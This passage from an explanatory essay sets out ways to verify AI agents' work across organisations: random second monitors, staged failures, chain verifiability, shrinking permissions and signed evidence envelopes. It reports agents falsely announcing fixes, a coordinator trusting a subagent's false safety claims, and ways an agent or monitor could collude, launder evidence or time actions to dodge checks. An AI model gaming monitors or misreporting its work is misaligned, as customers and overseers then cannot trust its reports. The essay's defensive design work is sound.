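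Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules. These factories could no longer choose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

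Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from choosing more honest auditors.

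The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because of cuts at the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The experiment tested the rules together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

A marketplace for agents could copy much of this. It could charge every listed agent the same fee, pay monitors from that pool regardless of what they find, and assign a monitor at random to each batch of jobs. Repeating a measurement on an agent would cost far less than sending technicians back up a chimney to repeat one there.

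Other features of the Gujarat audits would be harder to copy. The factories had to submit to audits, but B could move to a marketplace with no monitors. An agent's operator can also open a new account after a bad report, while a factory can't easily change its name and location. A second monitor can check a chimney a week later because the smoke will probably be similar, but nobody can go back and measure when A's file arrived, so the second monitor has to watch the same job at the same time as the first. The factories cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them. Honest reports about B will change its behaviour only if customers or the marketplace act on them.

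### Who checks the monitor

Suppose a second monitor watches a random 20% of jobs, and the first doesn't know which. If the first monitor conceals five late copies, the second has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of seeing at least one. If it conceals ten, the chance is 89%. This check fails if B bribes both monitors or if they share an owner, so the marketplace should draw the second one separately.

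A marketplace can also test a monitor by staging failures, as the auditor does with SAGA's registry. It could hire an agent to deliver some copies late on purpose and check whether the monitor reports them. The jobs must look ordinary. As with replay checks, if the monitor reports all of 59 randomly timed failures, the marketplace can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of such failures.

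If a monitor publishes its methods, outsiders can repeat its measurements and find honest mistakes, such as counting bytes but never comparing hashes. B can also use the published methods to work out when it can safely delete the file, so the monitor should publish its rules but take some later readings at random times.

Penalties have to reflect the chance of getting caught. If B offers $10 for each concealed failure and the second monitor would catch one in five, the first monitor has to lose more than $50 each time it is caught for the bribe to be unprofitable. A deposit held by the marketplace could cover this. But a person or program has to decide whether the monitor lied or made a mistake, and A has to trust whoever or whatever decides.

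Adding more monitors therefore changes whom A has to trust without removing the need for trust. Castillo and colleagues write that their design resolves the problem of who monitors the monitors, but A still has to rely on the chip maker and on whoever examined the monitoring software. A eventually has to accept some party without further evidence, and it makes sense to choose one that it depends on anyway.

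The storage company can monitor the copy's arrival. It could lie about when the file arrived, but A has already accepted the risk that it could lose the file. A can read the second site itself and needs no other monitor for an ordinary copy. To avoid relying on B's machine, A can keep the neighbouring folder on its own server and give B access to only the file B needs.

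## Chains of agents across organisations

A can still check for itself that its file reached the second site, however many agents handle it. Most of A's other checks get harder when B subcontracts. Suppose B accepts the order but has no account with the storage company, so it hires agent C, from another firm, to make the transfer. C reports to B that the copy is complete, and B passes this on to A.

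A can check the file's hash and arrival time, B's signed receipt for the order, and B's log up to when B hired C. A can't see C's tool calls or model, or whether C hired somebody else. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that each agent monitor the one it hired: B monitors C, and A monitors how well B can monitor C. A then doesn't have to investigate agents it didn't hire, but it learns about B's procedures and very little about this transfer. A can also make B liable for C's mistakes.

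### The Chain Verifiability Theorem

Zhou represents a job as a chain v₀ → v₁ → … → vₙ. The start, v₀, is a trusted person or organisation, and each later vᵢ is an agent that receives the output of the one before. An agent is verifiable if others can check that its declared model produced its output, for example by replay. The chain verifiability depth (CVD) is the position of the first agent that nobody can verify:

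CVD = min{*j* ≥ 1 : vⱼ is an unverifiable agent}, or *n* if there is none

By the theorem, if CVD = *k* < *n*, nobody can verify that the output of any agent after vₖ comes from a legitimate computation that began at v₀. This holds even if every later agent is fully verifiable.

Counting an agent once for each step it performs, A's job has five links. A's operator instructs A (v₁), A orders from B (v₂), B orders from C (v₃), C reports to B (v₄), and B reports to A (v₅). If nobody can verify C, the depth is 3, and the theorem applies to B's report and to whatever A concludes from it. The proof goes step by step:

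1. C may have run a different model, or none, and returned *o*′ instead of the output *o* that its declared model would have produced.
2. A verifier replays B's step with the input B received, which is *o*′. The replay succeeds because B processed *o*′ correctly.
3. This doesn't show whether *o*′ equals *o*, so B's report is a correct computation on an input of unknown origin.
4. B's report is the input to the next step, so the same argument applies there and at every step after it.

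Signatures don't help, since C can sign *o*′ as easily as *o*.

Most of this follows from the definitions. If "verified" means that somebody has checked every step back to v₀, a chain with one unchecked step is not verified. Step 2 is the useful part because it shows that better evidence about B can't make up for missing evidence about C. The definition of depth also has a flaw, because it assigns depth *n* both to a chain in which only the last agent is unverifiable and to a chain with no unverifiable agents.

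### Checking the result directly

The theorem concerns where a result came from, not whether it is right. C could deliver a perfect copy using an undeclared model, or damage the file using the declared one. A can check the copy without the chain by comparing hashes at the second site, which works no matter who moved the file.

This works only for what A can observe in the result. A can't tell from the hash whether C kept a copy of the file or sent one to a fourth company. A can reduce that risk by encrypting the file before B receives it, since the comparison works just as well with the hash of the encrypted file. Encryption wouldn't help with a translation, because C has to read the text, and A also has no simple way to check a translation's quality.

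Zhou's remedy is to add a checkpoint after an unverifiable agent, which can be a person, a second run of the same work, or a TEE. A person who reviews C's output, or a second agent that repeats the job, can judge its content but not its origin. A TEE can establish the origin only if C's work runs inside it. Zhou also advises using models that consistently reproduce their own answers for the middle of a chain and less consistent ones for the end. A company can do this with its own agents, but A can't choose C's model.

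Missing records break a chain in a similar way. To replay C's step, a verifier needs the order that B signed. If that record is missing, nobody can replay the step, however reproducible C's model is. The usable depth is therefore the smaller of the CVD and the position of the first missing record. B and C can also collude to sign an invented order.

Zhou tested the framework on groups of 5 to 20 agents under one coordinator, assuming that organisations are honest and only agents can be compromised. This assumption is much weaker between companies, because C's operator may itself want to deceive A.

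### Five links at 95%

Uncertainty accumulates along a chain as it does across the seven premises. If the evidence for each of the five links is sound with probability 0.95, and failures are independent, the probability that all the evidence is sound is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. For 95% confidence in the whole chain, each link would need about 99%. The probability is higher than 77% if the links tend to fail together, for instance because they all use the same brand of processor. If A's own reading of the second site is 99% reliable, it is better evidence of arrival than the whole chain.

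### What evidence needs to carry across a boundary

A's own reading can't show whether C was allowed to handle the file. According to Li and Xia's September 2026 reference model, a claim like this needs evidence that works across organisations when it depends on records or authority held by more than one organisation, someone has to act on it without letting its producer control both the claim and the proof, and it must remain checkable after a revocation, failure or dispute. If B and C belonged to one company with one set of rules, that company's own logs would be enough for its internal decisions.

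The table applies the model's main requirements to C's transfer.

| Requirement | Example for C's transfer |
|---|---|
| Issuer | C's operator, with the method for checking its signature |
| Subject and action | C wrote a copy of A's file, on an order from B |
| Scope | C may read this file and write to one folder, for this job only |
| Time | When C acted, when its operator issued the record, and when the record expires |
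| Capture scope | The log covers calls to the storage service but not reads on C's own disk |
| Missing evidence | A holds back payment until the storage company's receipt arrives |
| Challenge | Where A can submit a conflicting record, and who decides the dispute |

These records go into what Li and Xia call an envelope. Its fixed manifest identifies the job and the parties, and each party adds its own signed statements but cannot overwrite anyone else's. Every handover needs its own record of authority so that A can compare what it allowed B to do with what B allowed C to do. A also has to check whether C's authority was valid at the time of the transfer, not at the time of inspection.

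Capture scope determines what a gap in the log means. If C's log covers all disk reads and shows none in the neighbouring folder, this is some evidence that C left the folder alone. If the log doesn't cover disk reads, a missing entry isn't evidence of this. But C's operator fills in the capture scope field and could overstate what the log covers.

Li and Xia use the term "evidence laundering" for putting a false account into a well-formed, signed envelope. To guard against it, they require support beyond the producer's own signature. This can be a record from the other party, a working procedure for challenges, or an assessment that states what the assessor examined. For the copy, the storage company's receipt would be enough.

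Their model is a concept, not a working system. They propose testing future implementations with a report that really comes from one party but is false, and an independent record that contradicts it. An implementation fails the test if it relies on the false report.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) has the narrower aim of providing evidence for investigations after an incident, not proof that an output was harmless. The agent operator's software, not the model, hashes each output and signs the record. Investigators can then establish which company released those exact bytes and whether the previous company in the chain had authorised the handover.

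### Permissions that can only shrink

*InterSAGE*, the August 2026 protocol with a credential for every skill and tool, limits in advance what an agent may do. A registry signs each agent's identity card, which sets *S*max, the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. Before dealing with C, B verifies C's credentials and checks that the permissions each skill or tool requires are within C's *S*max. B also rejects credentials that are expired or revoked, or that name an agent other than C.

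An agent can create child agents whose permissions lie within its own, but only inside the same organisation's account. The paper calls delegation from one account to another "structurally impossible". B therefore has to deal with C as an equal, in a session with these permissions:

*S*session = *S*policy ∩ *S*max(B) ∩ *S*max(C)

*S*policy is what C's own rules allow B to do. Because the formula is an intersection, a mistake in those rules can't give either agent more than its certified limit.

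Limiting each link doesn't guarantee that the whole job stays within A's limits. Suppose A's certificate allows reading and writing, while B's and C's also allow deletion. A's session with B then excludes deletion, but B's session with C may include it, because the formula uses B's certified maximum, not the limits A and B agreed for this job. Li and Xia propose a separate record of authority for each handover, which would let A notice the difference.

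The intersection can also be too strict. If A isn't allowed to write to the second site, which may be why it hired B, then B can't write there during their session either. *InterSAGE* leaves formal proofs and performance tests to later papers, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works in practice.

### Different root authorities

A can use C's evidence only if C's certificate leads back to an authority that A accepts. In *InterSAGE*, all agents can rely on one registry. Twenty companies then need to accept only one root, instead of making 190 pairwise agreements. But an attacker who stole the registry's root key could forge identities for all twenty companies. According to the paper, there will probably be several registries, but it leaves the rules for how they recognise one another to future work.

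If A adds C's authority to its list, A also becomes exposed to that authority's mistakes about every other agent the authority certifies. In Li and Xia's scheme, each organisation can keep its own roots and agree in advance which issuers it will accept for which purpose. A could, for example, accept C's authority for transfer records but not for payments. Alternatively, B could check C's evidence and sign the result, but A would then have to trust that B really checked it.

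### Claims that agents repeat without checking

Agents don't always check each other's work. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) points out that the software that coordinates agents typically confirms that an agent followed the protocol and reported completion, not that its output is correct. In one test in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a coordinating agent asked a subagent to inspect a skill package and install it. The roster falsely listed the subagent as belonging to the coordinator's model family. The coordinator relied on the subagent's safety claims and didn't independently check them before or after the installation, although the recorded evidence contradicted them. This single case doesn't show how often coordinators do this.

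*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examined ten announcements in which agents in a live system declared that they had fixed something. For 40% of the claims about code, a mechanical check could not confirm that the named code existed and that something called it. The sample is too small to estimate a general rate. According to the paper, another agent that reads such an announcement may drop its own precautions because it believes that a safeguard is now active.

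*PCM* (2026), a proposed message protocol, routes an agent's tool calls through a signing service that the agent can't control. The service sets fields that let a verifier distinguish calls the service attested from results the agent only reported. Without these fields, the verifier couldn't tell whether B's statement that "the file arrived" rests on the storage company's receipt or only on C's word.

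B should therefore forward C's signed records instead of summarising them. A also has to watch for repetition, because a claim from C that arrives through both B and another agent still has only one source.

### Confidential logs

C may refuse to hand over its log because the log can reveal C's tools, prices and other customers. Li and Xia suggest an extract made for one recipient and one purpose, with a list of what C left out or blacked out. A can then decide whether the extract is enough. Even if C proves that the extract matches the full log, the log itself may be incomplete.

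The main alternative to handing over the records is to give a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose C promised B that it would finish the transfer within 20 seconds. C could commit to the recorded time and prove that it lies between 0 and 20 seconds without revealing the exact time or anything else in the log. Proving such a simple statement takes far less computation than proving a whole model run. Zhou's selective disclosure uses a similar technique to hide parts of a certificate.

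*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) notes that neither MCP nor A2A has a standard place for such proofs. It presents a working gateway that attaches them to MCP tool calls and A2A messages and refuses any request that lacks a required proof. In a chain, each agent can verify a separate proof from the previous agent, which adds a delay at every link but leaves a detailed record. Alternatively, one combined proof can cover *m* statements at the boundary. Its size grows only with log *m*, so doubling *m* adds a fixed amount, but the work of making the proof grows in proportion to *m*, and the record is less detailed. Unless the companies compute the combined proof jointly, whoever makes it has to know all the hidden figures, so C would have to reveal its own to B.

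The proof covers only the recorded figure, which may be false. The storage company's receipt solves this problem for A's file copy and reveals nothing about C's business. But there is usually no comparable record from an outside party for a supplier's carbon footprint.

To address this, CCTI, the research centre announced in November 2026, is developing attestations that tie data to its source and proofs that combine them without disclosing the data. Its grant comes from *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) for secure coordination between agents. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) planned for three research centres and offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects of three to 18 months. Software for attaching proofs to agents' messages already exists, but CCTI has not finished its system for tying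 those proofs to facts about the physical world.
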